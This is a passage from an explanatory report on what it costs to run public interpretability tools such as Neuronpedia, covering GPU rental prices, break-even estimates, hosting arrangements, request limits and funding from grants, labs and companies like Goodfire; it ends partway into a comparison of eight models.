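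Neuronpedia added Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, in August 2025, after Anthropic's fellows trained transcoders for it. The team limited prompts for the new model to 64 tokens until it could add memory savings from a new version of circuit-tracer (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so a 64-token limit excludes most of the reasoning that makes them interesting to trace.

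The same release let visitors steer Gemma's features from inside a graph to test whether the graph is right. When Lin suppressed the features for Texas in the Dallas graph, the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Hanna and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and amplified features for California, and the most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Each test is another live request, so one graph can lead to many more requests.

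Support for Gemma 3 followed in January 2026 with version 0.3.1 of circuit-tracer. Earlier versions worked only with models defined in TransformerLens, but this one could use nnsight to trace almost any model on Hugging Face. According to circuit-tracer's documentation, nnsight is slower and uses more memory. Gemma Scope 2 had already supplied transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. When Chanin and colleagues announced the release on 28 January, Neuronpedia was still uploading dashboard examples and labels for some of these models and expected to finish in mid-February.

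In April 2026, Neuronpedia added graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that also include attention features, using a method from OpenMOSS. Ordinary graphs show what information moves between tokens but can't explain why the model moved it, because the program freezes the attention patterns. The new graphs can explain some of this, but they need two sets of dashboards, one for the transcoder features and one for the attention features (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*).

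### The Claude graphs

Neuronpedia also hosts graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic made for its own research and published in 2025. Visitors choose them from the same menu as the Gemma graphs and can follow the links, read about the features and group them. But they can't change the prompt or steer a feature, because only Anthropic can run the model.

Like static feature pages, these graphs require no GPU time from Neuronpedia, however large the model is. Anthropic paid for the expensive part, which included training cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features, about 70 times as many as in the ordinary set for Gemma 2 2B.

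The Claude graphs also show more complicated behaviour than the ones visitors can generate. According to the joint report on Neuronpedia, the mechanisms researchers found in small open models were often less exciting than those in Haiku, which included planning ahead and holding back made-up answers. A reader who doubts a Haiku graph can try a similar prompt on Gemma, but a different result might only mean that the two models work differently.

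## What the GPUs cost and how access is rationed

Making an attribution graph takes a few seconds of GPU time, but a host that keeps a server ready pays for the GPU all day. For any live request,

cost per request = hourly price × number of GPUs ÷ requests served per hour

The cost per graph can depend far more on the number of requests than on the price of the GPU. In the summer of 2025, people generated about 40 graphs a day on Neuronpedia. In late 2026, the GPU rental company Runpod listed a card with enough memory to trace Gemma 2 2B at $0.27 an hour, or $6.48 a day, in its *GPU Cloud Pricing*. At 40 graphs a day, that is 16 cents per graph, although each graph takes only five seconds of computing, worth less than a twentieth of a cent. During the two weeks after the launch, when people made about 330 graphs a day, the same card would have cost 2 cents per graph.

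Utilisation is the share of paid GPU time in which the GPU does useful work. Halving it doubles the cost of every request. The table shows the effect for steering Llama 3.3 70B on two GPUs that together cost $4.18 an hour, if each request takes two seconds and the server handles them one at a time.

| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 100% | $0.0023 |
| 240 | 13% | $0.017 |
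| 24 | 1.3% | $0.17 |
| 1 | 0.06% | $4.18 |

A faster engine that generates many replies at once would lower the cost in the first row but not in the last, because a server with one visitor an hour has no simultaneous requests to combine.

### Rental prices in late 2026

At the end of November 2025, renting a GPU from Runpod or its competitors Lambda and Vast AI cost an average of about 2 cents an hour per gigabyte of memory. A year later, the 21 GPUs on Runpod's main price list averaged 2.9 cents. The two averages cover different sets of GPUs, so the increase is approximate. The table gives some individual prices, including those from Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* and Modal's *Pricing as magical as our product*, dated mid-October to early December 2026.

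| GPU | Memory | Provider | Price per hour | Per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5000 | 24 GB | Runpod | $0.27 | 1.1 cents |
| A40 | 48 GB | Runpod | $0.59 | 1.2 cents |
| A6000 | 48 GB | Lambda | $1.09 | 2.3 cents |
| A100 PCIe | 80 GB | Runpod | $2.09 | 2.6 cents |
| A100 | 80 GB | Modal | $2.69 | 3.4 cents |
| B300 | 288 GB | Runpod | $8.99 | 3.1 cents |
| H100 SXM | 80 GB | Lambda | $4.29 | 5.4 cents |
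| H100 SXM | 80 GB | Runpod | $4.39 | 5.5 cents |

A gigabyte of memory costs more than four times as much on an H100 as on an A40. Much of the higher price is for speed, which a busy commercial service needs. A feature database with few visitors per model mainly needs enough memory to keep the model loaded, so older cards suit it better.

Prices rose for most of 2026. Lambda raised its hourly price for each H100 in an eight-GPU machine from $2.99 in January to $3.99 by October. Runpod's A40 price rose from $0.40 to $0.59 in a year. Modal raised its H100 price by 9% between April and December but cut the price of the T4, an old card with little memory, by about the same percentage.

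That trend may be ending. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply of Nvidia chips. Advertised prices also overstate what some customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared a mid-October price of $2.74 an hour, from an index of actual transactions, with a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised offers. A small research site renting two GPUs by the month may not get those lower prices.

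### Break-even for a 70-billion-parameter model

Llama 3.3 70B and its SAE need about 145 gigabytes of GPU memory, including room for some conversations, which fits on two 80-gigabyte GPUs. At the 2025 average price of 2 cents per gigabyte per hour, the two GPUs cost $3.20 an hour, or about $2,300 a month if the server runs continuously.

One company has put a price on this kind of access. During a closed beta in 2024, Goodfire's *Trial Pricing* set a rate of $0.88 per million tokens for 70B models and $0.18 for 8B models, counting both input and output. To pay the 2025 rent at the higher rate, a host would have to sell

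$2,336 ÷ $0.88 ≈ 2,700 million tokens a month

That is 2.7 billion tokens, or 1,000 a second without pause. The sample steering request on Neuronpedia generates at most 96 tokens, so this rate equals more than ten such requests a second.

With late-2026 prices, break-even is further away unless the host uses older cards.

| Hardware | Rent per month | Tokens per month | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
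| 160 GB at the 2025 average | $2,300 | 2.7 billion | 1,000 |
| Four A40s, Runpod | $1,700 | 2.0 billion | 750 |
| Two A100s, Runpod | $3,050 | 3.5 billion | 1,300 |
| Two H100s at the transaction price | $4,000 | 4.5 billion | 1,700 |
| Two H100s, Lambda | $6,100 | 7.0 billion | 2,600 |

The A40s are the cheapest way to get enough memory, but they read it more slowly, at about 0.7 terabytes a second each. A single reply would take roughly 40% longer than on the A100s, and the server would have to split the model across four GPUs.

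Two A100s might barely process the required number of tokens. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so if each GPU sustains 100 trillion operations a second, the pair can process at most 1,430 tokens a second. Breaking even would then require 92% utilisation. Public websites rarely have demand that steady, because traffic from each region falls overnight.

The cost of hosting the 8B model is easier to cover, because it needs about a ninth as many operations per token as the larger model, but Goodfire charged a fifth as much for it. One A100 running an 8B model could process about 6,250 tokens a second and would cover its rent at 3,200, or 52% utilisation. A host could also use a cheaper card, since the weights take up only 16 gigabytes.

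More efficient models and software can lower these thresholds. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from September 2026, estimates that running open-weight models on rented hardware costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens at full utilisation. At Goodfire's higher rate, a host with costs in that range would break even at 14% to 40% utilisation. But the estimate covers ordinary text generation, and a host that also searches features or saves activations would process fewer tokens on the same hardware.

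The break-even calculations leave out salaries, tax, and a backup server. They also assume that customers would still pay a trial price from 2024, which Goodfire expected to change before its public launch. However, storing the weights at 8 bits would let Llama fit on one GPU and halve the rent, if its features still worked. A long-term contract could also lower the rent.

### Four ways to provide the model

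The simplest arrangement is to keep a server running all the time for each model. The host can also rent GPUs only when visitors arrive, share one server among several research groups, or sell access by the token. The table compares these four arrangements for Llama 3.3 70B, using Runpod's A100 prices.

| Arrangement | Cost of a month with no visitors | Wait for one short reply | Likely failure |
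|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on server | $3,050 | About 2 seconds | A crash takes the model offline until it reloads |
| Serverless workers | $10 for storing the files | Over a minute | No GPU is free, or the provider interrupts the job |
| Shared research server | $3,050, which the groups can split | Seconds, plus any queue | One user's large job delays everyone else's |
| Sale by the token | Nothing for the customer, $3,050 for the seller | About 2 seconds | The seller changes the price or withdraws the product |

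**Always-on servers.** The host can reduce the rent by accepting less reliable machines. Runpod's cheaper tier, Community Cloud, offers the A100 from $1.19 an hour, which would bring the monthly bill down to about $1,700. Lambda rents out 80-gigabyte A100s only in groups of eight, at $2.79 per GPU an hour, so a host that needed two would pay $16,300 a month for all eight.

**Serverless workers.** On a serverless platform, the provider starts a GPU worker when a request arrives and stops it when there is nothing left to do. The wait while a new worker loads the model is called a cold start. Runpod charges for loading the model, processing the request, and the time the worker then stays on in case another request arrives, which is five seconds by default.

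The hourly price is also higher, at $2.99 for a serverless A100 compared with $2.09 for an ordinary one. If Llama loads at two gigabytes a second, one isolated steering request on two GPUs costs

(70 + 2 + 5) seconds × $5.98 ÷ 3,600 seconds ≈ 13 cents

Loading accounts for 91% of the bill. Even so, ten isolated visits a day would cost $1.28 with the serverless option, while the always-on server costs $100 a day. Serverless stays cheaper up to about 33 isolated visits an hour, at which point the workers are on 70% of the time.

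The wait is a bigger problem than the price. A visitor who spends 20 seconds reading the two replies and then moves the slider would wait another 70 seconds, because the worker has already stopped. Keeping the worker on for five minutes after each request would prevent this, but a visitor who clicked once and left would then cost 62 cents.

Small models suit serverless hosting much better. Gemma 2 2B and its 26 SAEs take up about 9 gigabytes, which load in under five seconds at the same speed. On a 24-gigabyte worker at $0.75 an hour, an isolated steering request would cost about a fifth of a cent.

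Published figures for cold starts are hard to compare with these estimates. The AWS Marketplace listing *Modal* gives one second as the shortest time to start a GPU container, the package that holds the program, but a large model still has to load after that. CostBench, a price-comparison site, puts Runpod's cold starts at 30 to 60 seconds, but the time must vary with the size of the model.

Modal can interrupt jobs that run at its base price, and it charges three times as much for jobs it won't interrupt. That raises the price of an A100 from $2.69 to $8.07 an hour, nearly four times Runpod's always-on price. A feature browser could probably tolerate interruptions, since a visitor who loses a 48-token reply can click again.

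In Modal's example, a customer who needs 50 GPUs on average and would otherwise reserve 75 saves 12%. Feature databases can save much more because demand for them is so low. A GPU that made 40 graphs a day at five seconds each would be busy 0.2% of the time, compared with 67% for the 75 reserved GPUs in Modal's example.

NDIF, the research service behind nnsight, lets many researchers experiment on one loaded copy of a model. nnsight sends each researcher's instructions to the server, which carries them out while running the model on that researcher's text. Any changes these instructions make apply only to that request and do not alter the weights, so other researchers can use the same model afterwards.

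*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of a European version at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. Twenty-nine researchers applied, and the team accepted 16, partly based on whether their experiments would fit the hardware. The pilot ran for six weeks in May and June 2025 on eight A6000 GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

Three models took up all eight GPUs. A 70B model from DeepSeek used five, an 8B model used two, and GPT-2 Small used one. At 16 bits per parameter, the three models' weights add up to about 157 gigabytes, or 41% of the available memory. Each model also needed working memory, but other models couldn't use what was left on its GPUs, so almost all of GPT-2 Small's 48-gigabyte card sat idle.

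The number of requests rose from a handful a day to over 700 on the busiest day, an average of one every two minutes. Renting the same eight GPUs from Lambda would cost $209 a day in late 2026, so even on that day each request would have cost about 30 cents. Many of the requests probably needed more computation than a steering click, since the researchers were tracing how information moved through the models, but GPU utilisation may still have been low.

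Heithoff and colleagues report that the server was stable overall, although models sometimes froze and errors interrupted some experiments. Models spread over several GPUs occasionally crashed. Some users waited up to 30 minutes to download activations. At 100 megabits a second, a 30-minute download would be 22.5 gigabytes, about as much as a 70B model of this kind produces at one hook point per layer for 17,000 tokens. Neuronpedia mostly avoids this problem because it sends visitors short lists of features instead of raw activations.

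About half of the users who gave feedback estimated that the service saved them 10% to 30% of their time, and another third estimated 30% to 50%. Few responded, so satisfied users may be overrepresented.

Sharing a server doesn't always save money. If 16 researchers shared two A100s that were always on, they would pay for 730 hours a month, or about 46 hours each. If they needed less than that on average, they would spend less in total by each renting two GPUs only for the hours they worked. But then each researcher would have to set up the software, load the model, and start a server before trying even a quick idea.

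University supercomputers usually run jobs for a fixed time and then stop them, which is a problem for a shared server that has to answer requests at any hour. The eDIF team ran the software on one at Friedrich-Alexander University by rebuilding parts of it to meet the centre's security rules, but the time limit remained.

Under per-token pricing, customers pay only for the tokens they use. At Goodfire's trial price, the 96 tokens of Neuronpedia's sample steering request would cost less than a hundredth of a cent. When customers only wanted a list of active features, Goodfire charged for the input tokens alone, so running the usual sample of 3.1 million tokens through a 70B model would have cost $2.77. The seller pays for idle GPU time, so it needs enough customers to keep the GPUs busy between any one customer's requests.

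### Request limits

Neuronpedia doesn't charge visitors for live requests, so it limits how many they can make. According to Neuronpedia, the limit for steering was still 240 requests an hour in mid-November 2026. That is one every 15 seconds, so someone reading the replies would rarely reach the limit.

A researcher sending requests from a program would quickly reach the limit. Steering once with each of the 16,384 features in a small SAE would take 68 hours. Trying ten prompts at five strengths for every feature, as in the earlier example of prepared replies, would take 142 days. At Goodfire's trial price for a 70B model, the same experiment would cost about $50 with 20-token prompts, if Goodfire's server could handle it and the researcher had access to the beta. Paying by use therefore suits anyone with a small research budget and a large experiment better than a request limit, which favours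 people who explore a few features by hand.

The steering limit also favours people who use large models. A request to steer Llama 3.3 70B takes longer than the same request on Gemma 2 2B and needs two GPUs instead of one, so it uses about 27 times as much GPU time, but both count equally toward the limit.

For natural language autoencoders, Lin and Chanin set a default limit of 120 explanation requests an hour for each user in May 2026, "to ensure everyone has access". This is fewer requests than the steering limit allows, but each can cover 16 tokens. If the model writes 150 tokens about each token, a user can generate 288,000 tokens an hour, compared with 23,000 for 240 sample steering requests.

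The two limits are closer in GPU time. For Llama, 120 full explanation requests would occupy one GPU for about ten minutes, plus the time to run the original model. An hour's allowance of sample steering requests would occupy two GPUs for about seven minutes, or 14 GPU-minutes. The explanation limit suits someone studying a few important words. Explaining every token of a 500-token conversation takes 32 requests, so a user could do this for only three such conversations in an hour.

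Neuronpedia limits each request to Llama 3.3 70B to four prompts of 256 tokens, which also restricts the length of the text. In November 2025, it announced the model as arriving in time for rebuttals at ICLR, a machine learning conference where authors answer reviewers' criticisms before the final decision. Sending four prompts together suits researchers testing many short examples under a deadline. It is less useful for studying long documents or a reasoning model's working, because when a 1,000-token text is split into four prompts, the later ones lose their context.

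Combining prompts saves the host little computing. At the speeds assumed above, two GPUs take about 0.7 seconds to process four full prompts, whether they arrive together or separately. Combining them avoids rereading the weights for each prompt, which would add a tenth of a second in total, and leaves the server fewer requests to handle. The researcher gains much more if the limit counts each batch as one request, because the hourly allowance then covers four times as many prompts.

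The limits on explanations and on Llama prompts may now be higher, because they date from before August 2026, when Neuronpedia's new engine allowed the site to raise its limits. The steering limit was published after that change.

Researchers who need more explanations than the limit allows can email the team. This lets Neuronpedia support a promising experiment without raising the limit for everyone, and the researcher doesn't need a budget. But somebody has to read the emails, and researchers who already know the team may find it easier to ask. A student with an unusual idea might not realize that exceptions are possible.

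Hourly limits don't prevent queues. If the Llama server handled sample steering requests one at a time, nine people using their full allowance would keep it busy for the whole hour. The server could support more people by handling requests together, but a popular demonstration could still bring too many users at once.

The European pilot processed requests in the order they arrived, so a two-second test submitted just after a long experiment would have to wait for the whole experiment to finish. Heithoff and colleagues propose reserved time slots or a GPU quota for each user. If the quota were measured in GPU-seconds, one Llama request would use as much of it as 27 Gemma requests, and researchers could choose between a few long experiments and many short ones.

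## Who pays

Request limits hold down Neuronpedia's GPU bill, which visitors don't pay. In January 2025, Neuronpedia said it had "no method or plans for monetization". The most detailed public account of its finances is from early 2024, when Lin asked for $250,000 a year on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund.

### A budget from 2024

Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders* gives monthly amounts for everything except taxes. The yearly amounts are below.

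| Item | Per year | Share of $250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | $90,000 | 36% |
| Lin's living costs | $60,000 to $84,000 | 24% to 34% |
| Servers and databases | $36,000 to $60,000 | 14% to 24% |
| Contractors and other help | $36,000 | 14% |

Even at the high estimate, servers and databases would have cost less than federal, state and local taxes. Lin noted that the tax figure might be higher if he were paid as an independent contractor.

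After paying taxes and contractors, Lin had about $10,300 a month left to cover both the servers and his own rent, insurance and other living costs.

The servers were cheap because they used CPUs instead of GPUs, and CPUs were just about enough for GPT-2 Small. Lin wanted to add GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, but thought a GPU with enough memory would be too expensive. In late 2026, GPT-2 XL would fit on a GPU that rents for about $200 a month. Llama 3.3 70B needs two A100s at $3,050 a month, roughly the low estimate for all of Neuronpedia's servers and databases in 2024.

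Lin described $250,000 as close to the minimum and $500,000 as ideal. He was working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the programming, design, support and fundraising himself, so he would have used the extra money to hand tasks to contractors.

Lin wrote in the request that the money would cover February 2023 to February 2024, but he probably meant the year starting in February 2024, because he also wrote that earlier funding had run out by 9 February 2024 and that the first milestone was due on 1 July. He has since closed the request, calling it "a little outdated" and saying that it no longer reflects Neuronpedia's situation. The request still shows how a one-person host expected to spend its money, but today's GPU costs are probably much higher.

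### Grants and donations

Lin's first grants were small. In 2023, Austin Chen of Manifund gave him $2,500 for the neuron game he had already built. Chen thought the work would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market. Lin also won a $25,000 grant from another funder. When the money ran out in February 2024, he paid the bills himself and applied to OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on risks from advanced AI. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Neuronpedia a year of funding. Neuronpedia does not currently list OpenAI as a supporter.

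The fund's report for that period, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), doesn't mention the Neuronpedia grant, but its figures give an idea of the grant's likely size. The fund paid 141 grantees $5.36 million in 11 months, an average of $38,000 each. Lin's full request would have taken almost 5% of the total. Longterm Wiki lists a $90,000 grant from the same fund in April 2024, which paid Bryce Meyer to maintain TransformerLens for a year.

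Donors find infrastructure hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues describe a disagreement over a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for people in AI safety. One fund manager argued that good infrastructure often helps many people in ways that are hard to trace, but two others who examined the application weren't convinced. The fund voted to approve the grant.

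Neuronpedia has the same difficulty. If a researcher tests a feature on the site for ten minutes and abandons a bad idea, the time saved won't appear in any paper. To address this, Lin promised in the request to produce two technical notes in 2024, each with three case studies of research that Neuronpedia had sped up.

Donors also change their priorities. The Long-Term Future Fund later became stricter about mechanistic interpretability, the kind of research Neuronpedia serves, because it thought other funders were now supporting the field. Zhang and colleagues call this a mild to moderate change. They also report that the fund's general standard for grants had moved up and down as the donations it received changed, and was highest around September 2023. A host that depends on such a fund could lose its grant because other funders have entered the field or because the fund itself is short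 of money.

By 2026 Neuronpedia listed several backers, including Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the Long-Term Future Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic and Manifund, but not how much each gave. Its fiscal sponsor is Ashgro, a nonprofit that receives money on behalf of other projects, so Lin probably doesn't have to report money for servers on a personal tax return.

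Anyone can donate through Ashgro. Decode argues on its donation page that even a 0.01% increase in the chance of a good outcome from AI would be worth many lives. An effect of that size would justify almost any budget, but nobody has measured whether the site has one. The only donor shown by name is David Chanin, who trained many of the SAEs on the site.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder of AI safety, doesn't appear to have supported Neuronpedia in 2025. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) covers most of that year's $34.3 million in recommendations. It lists several projects that receive money through Ashgro, such as AI Safety Camp ($200,000), but not Decode Research or Neuronpedia. Decode may not have applied.

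Some donors pay for a single job instead of a year of operation. In Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, Decode asked for money to make dashboards and labels for 40 million Gemma Scope features, of which it had finished about 20%. All of the money would go to computing. At EleutherAI's rates, labelling 40 million features would cost about $35,000 or $227,000, depending on the labelling model. At the disk speed assumed earlier, the dashboards would take 600 to 1,000 GPU-hours, which would cost at most $2,000 at $2 an hour.

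A job like this suits donors because it has a fixed end and a result they can inspect. Lin thought the job could fail only if something strange happened, such as computing suddenly costing ten times as much. A steering server is harder to fund with donations because it will need the same amount of money again next year.

Neel Nanda encouraged Decode to ask for the dashboard money and expected to provide at least part of it. Nanda, who built the neuron viewer that inspired Neuronpedia, now leads the Google DeepMind team that trained the Gemma Scope SAEs. He also has a budget to distribute through Manifund. Manifund lists $6,800 from him for Decode's software and $13,000 for TransformerLens, but nothing for the dashboards, so the dashboard money may have come another way.

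The reasons for the $6,800 were mainly about staffing. In Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*, Nanda praises Lin's engineering but says he was sad that Curt Tigges, Decode's main researcher, had decided to leave. He wanted someone with research experience to work alongside Lin, so he asked Chanin to apply.

If donations stopped, the team would probably cut live inference first, since it can cancel a rented GPU immediately and keep the dashboards online. In early 2024, Lin could cover a gap himself because the servers and databases cost at most $5,000 a month. That would be much harder for him now that more than 20 models run live.

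### What the AI labs contribute

Anthropic gives Neuronpedia money, but AI labs contribute much more visibly by training what it hosts. Of the nine releases Neuronpedia features on its front page, five come from Anthropic or researchers in its fellowship programme, and two from Google DeepMind. The other two come from OpenMOSS at Fudan University and from the researchers Adam Karvonen and Can Rager.

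Training the SAEs and transcoders in such releases would be a heavy expense for a small nonprofit. Anthropic estimated that a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B would take 210 H100-hours to train, which would cost about $900 at Runpod's late-2026 price. The one for Gemma 2 9B would cost about $17,000. The first Gemma Scope release used a fifth as much computation as GPT-3. At the same speed per GPU, that would take roughly 35,000 H100-hours and cost roughly $150,000. These sums leave out storage, salaries and failed attempts, and Google used its own chips, but they suggest that one release can cost more than half of Lin's annual request.

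In return, a lab gets a public interface for its method without building or running one. Anthropic says its fellows led the circuit-tracing project in collaboration with Decode, and it sends readers to Neuronpedia to explore the graphs. Outside researchers can then test the method on open models, and may find faults the lab missed.

The labs that release SAEs and transcoders don't necessarily pay for the GPUs that visitors later use to run them. If Anthropic gave Neuronpedia nothing more, the existing transcoders would still work, but Neuronpedia would need other money to keep running them. If the labs kept donating but stopped releasing SAEs, Neuronpedia could afford its servers but would gradually run out of new models that people wanted to study.

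Labs also affect how openly the host can raise money. Chen complained that Decode's request for money for dashboards was rather sparse. Lin replied that he had worried about revealing details that Google DeepMind might want kept private. He then added links and a fuller description because Gemma Scope was already public.

### Governments and universities

The US National Science Foundation supports NDIF, the shared research service behind nnsight, with a grant of about $9 million, 36 times what Lin asked for in 2024. A grant that size can pay for staff and large GPU machines over several years.

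Universities can combine public grants with private ones. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research 2024* (2024) records a grant of $1,095,017 over two years for David Bau's research on interpreting language models. Bau also leads NDIF, which the announcement doesn't mention. Neuronpedia has no comparable university to provide salaries or a machine room.

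If NDIF's public funding ended, researchers could still use nnsight on their own machines, but most of them couldn't load the largest models.

### Ember

Goodfire raised $7 million in August 2024 and launched a paid service called Ember that December. Programmers could use Ember to search for features in Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, see which were active on a text, and steer the model. Goodfire called it the first hosted API for mechanistic interpretability, although Neuronpedia had opened its own in March. In the announcement, Goodfire invited AI researchers to use Ember for alignment work and named Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs as early partners.

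In January 2025, Goodfire put Ember's SAEs on Hugging Face for anyone to download. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, the aim was to speed up research, especially on large models. The company also had a commercial reason, since the announcement directed readers to Ember's documentation and invited anyone who wanted similar work on their own model to get in touch.

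Researchers still needed an account or their own GPUs to use the SAEs on Llama 70B. By August 2025, Ember charged $1.90 per million tokens for larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B and $0.35 for smaller ones such as Llama 3.1 8B, according to *Goodfire* (Mehta, 2025). Each organisation could use at most 50,000 tokens a minute across the service. Mehta takes the strict limits as a sign that computing was Goodfire's main cost.

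The limit looks sensible for a small number of GPUs. It works out to 833 tokens a second, more than half of what a pair of A100s could process under the earlier assumptions. A customer who used the full allowance all month would pay about $4,200, enough to rent the pair, but few customers would need that rate around the clock.

In April 2025 Goodfire added a note to the launch announcement saying that Ember had become a general-purpose platform for many kinds of AI model, and that the service for the two Llama models was an early application. That year it also raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* says the company will develop Ember "in partnership with customers". One of its partners was the Arc Institute, whose model processes DNA sequences.

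Goodfire now promotes a product called Silico, which includes an agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* puts the price for businesses at $1,000 per user per month, and says that Goodfire's research projects for individual clients can easily cost seven figures. Each month, one Silico user brings in the same revenue as 526 million tokens sold at Ember's higher price. A million-dollar project would pay for two A100s for 27 years.

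It is unclear whether the public can still use the Ember API. Goodfire's *Quickstart* tells users to get a key through its platform or from support, while Goodfire's *Customer Stories* asks people interested in Ember to contact the company. Goodfire's Silico page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, requires visitors to request access. API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, a third-party profile from October 2026, still lists the API but says Goodfire is moving its interpretability work into Silico. The profile describes published documents, so the listing doesn't prove that new users can get a key.

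AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* reports that Goodfire raised another $150 million in 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, so lack of money doesn't explain the change. Investors expect the company to grow, and selling steering requests to independent researchers is a slow way to grow. If Goodfire's customers or investors lose interest, the company can change the product again.

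Goodfire released the weights of its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B for free, so visitors to Neuronpedia can use it without paying. Goodfire paid to train the SAE, and Neuronpedia and its donors now pay to run it. If Goodfire had kept the weights private, nobody else could have offered the same features, regardless of what happened to Ember.

### Running a copy, and free storage

Neuronpedia's code and data are open, so users can also take on the hosting cost by running their own copy. The setup guide on Ecosyste.ms explains how to create a local database and import data. Browsing a few SAEs this way costs almost nothing, but steering still requires a machine that can run the model.

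Renting a GPU makes most sense for heavy users. The experiment described earlier, with 819,200 steered replies, would take 142 days under Neuronpedia's request limit. Renting a 24-gigabyte card for a week to run it on Gemma 2 2B would cost about $45. If the card generated one 48-token reply at a time, each in an eighth of a second, the job would take 28 hours and cost less than $8.

The researcher also has to install everything and fix whatever breaks. Two days of an engineer's time could easily cost more than the GPU. The trouble may be worth it for a company studying private text or an unreleased model, because the data can stay on its own machines.

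When heavy users move to private copies, Neuronpedia saves GPU time but may lose the labels and comments they write, which other people can't see unless those users send them back. The copies could keep parts of the database available if Neuronpedia closed, and a user who runs out of money would close only their own copy.

Hugging Face covers another part of the cost by storing models and SAEs. Neuronpedia's account there, which has a paid PRO subscription, lists 35 models. One is the 8-bit verbalizer for Llama 3.3 70B, whose 71 billion parameters take up about 71 gigabytes. At Amazon's prices, storing a file that size would cost $1.63 a month and each download would cost $6.40, so free downloads are the more valuable part of the service.

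Hugging Face sells computing and business accounts, and its large free collection attracts potential customers. If Hugging Face started charging for downloads, Neuronpedia's dashboards would still open, since Neuronpedia keeps their data in its own database. But SAELens loads SAEs from Hugging Face, so researchers would have to pay or find the weights elsewhere. A server that was already running would keep working until it had to reload its model.

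### Should users pay?

In 2023, a visitor to Lin's first Manifund page who liked the neuron game asked him to sell a subscription, and Lin replied, "If only!" His 2024 funding request promised "free, open, and frictionless hosting for all interpretability researchers".

Free access suits a database whose users also improve it. According to Neuronpedia, the site exists for people to contribute data that helps explain models, and a fee would discourage casual visitors who might write a label or report a mistake. A charge for reading dashboards would be especially hard to justify, because sending one record from S3 costs less than a thousandth of a cent and collecting the payment would cost more than serving the page.

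There may also be too few users to charge. To raise $250,000 a year at $20 a month, Neuronpedia would need 1,042 subscribers. People made about 40 attribution graphs a day in the summer of 2025, which doesn't suggest that thousands of researchers depend on the site daily. At Silico's price, 21 users would be enough, but most students and independent researchers couldn't afford it.

The argument for charging is that it can give a host a more dependable income and let heavy users buy what they need. Mehta quotes Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, who argued before founding the company that businesses could grow much faster than nonprofits and bring new money into AI safety. Goodfire's fundraising supports his argument. Charging also shows which tools people value, which a grant committee has to guess.

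But customers may not value a public database enough to pay for it. Goodfire found a better business helping companies with their own models. Charging by the token would also do little for unpopular models, because fees from their few users wouldn't cover the cost of the hours when the models sit idle.

A mixed arrangement seems more promising. Neuronpedia could keep dashboards and small experiments free, and charge companies or well-funded laboratories for large jobs or a reserved server. A laboratory that wanted Llama 3.3 70B available for a month could pay the $3,050 rent, and other visitors could use the server whenever it had spare capacity. The team would have to send invoices and handle complaints from paying customers, which could take engineers away from the free service.

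### What happens when grants end

Lin and Bloom took biology's shared databases as their model. The 2024 request on Manifund cites databases of genes, proteins and diseases, and Bloom had worked with biomedical data at a software company. In *Longevity of Biological Databases* (2015), Attwood and colleagues followed up 326 biological databases and found that more than 60% were defunct within 18 years. At a constant rate, that is about 5% of the remaining databases each year.

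A database can lose its grant while people still need it. The Arabidopsis Information Resource, which holds genetic data on a small plant that many biologists study, lost its National Science Foundation funding in 2013. It survived by selling subscriptions, mostly to institutions, and releases its data free after a year. A one-year delay would do more damage to Neuronpedia, because a plant's genes hardly change, but researchers may have moved on to a newer language model by the time its features became free.

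Losing some old feature records is less serious than losing old gene records. A gene database from 2008 may still contain the best description of some gene, but fewer researchers will need every feature of an SAE once a better one replaces it. Neuronpedia's founders expected parts of the site to be useful only briefly, and said the team would remove tools that didn't help. The old records still matter to anyone checking a published claim about them.

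Neuronpedia has outlasted its first year of funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, and it announced new neurons and tools on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, as recently as 9 November 2026. Its public files would also be cheap to preserve. At the storage prices given earlier, a university could keep all five terabytes for $900 to $1,400 a year, after an initial download that would cost Neuronpedia about $450. The licence allows this, but somebody has to make the copy before the original account closes.

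## How cost shapes what the public can explore

Storing five terabytes of old records costs about $1,000 a year, while keeping one large model running can cost several times that each month. If cost determined what Neuronpedia's visitors could explore, they would find less in the larger models. The largest model on the site is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has about 280 billion parameters according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash — early-lens & J-lens artifacts*, a collection of research files on Hugging Face.

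### Eight models compared

The feature counts below are for one set of SAEs or transcoders per model, though some models have several. A dash means the answer isn't clear from Neuronpedia's model pages and announcements.

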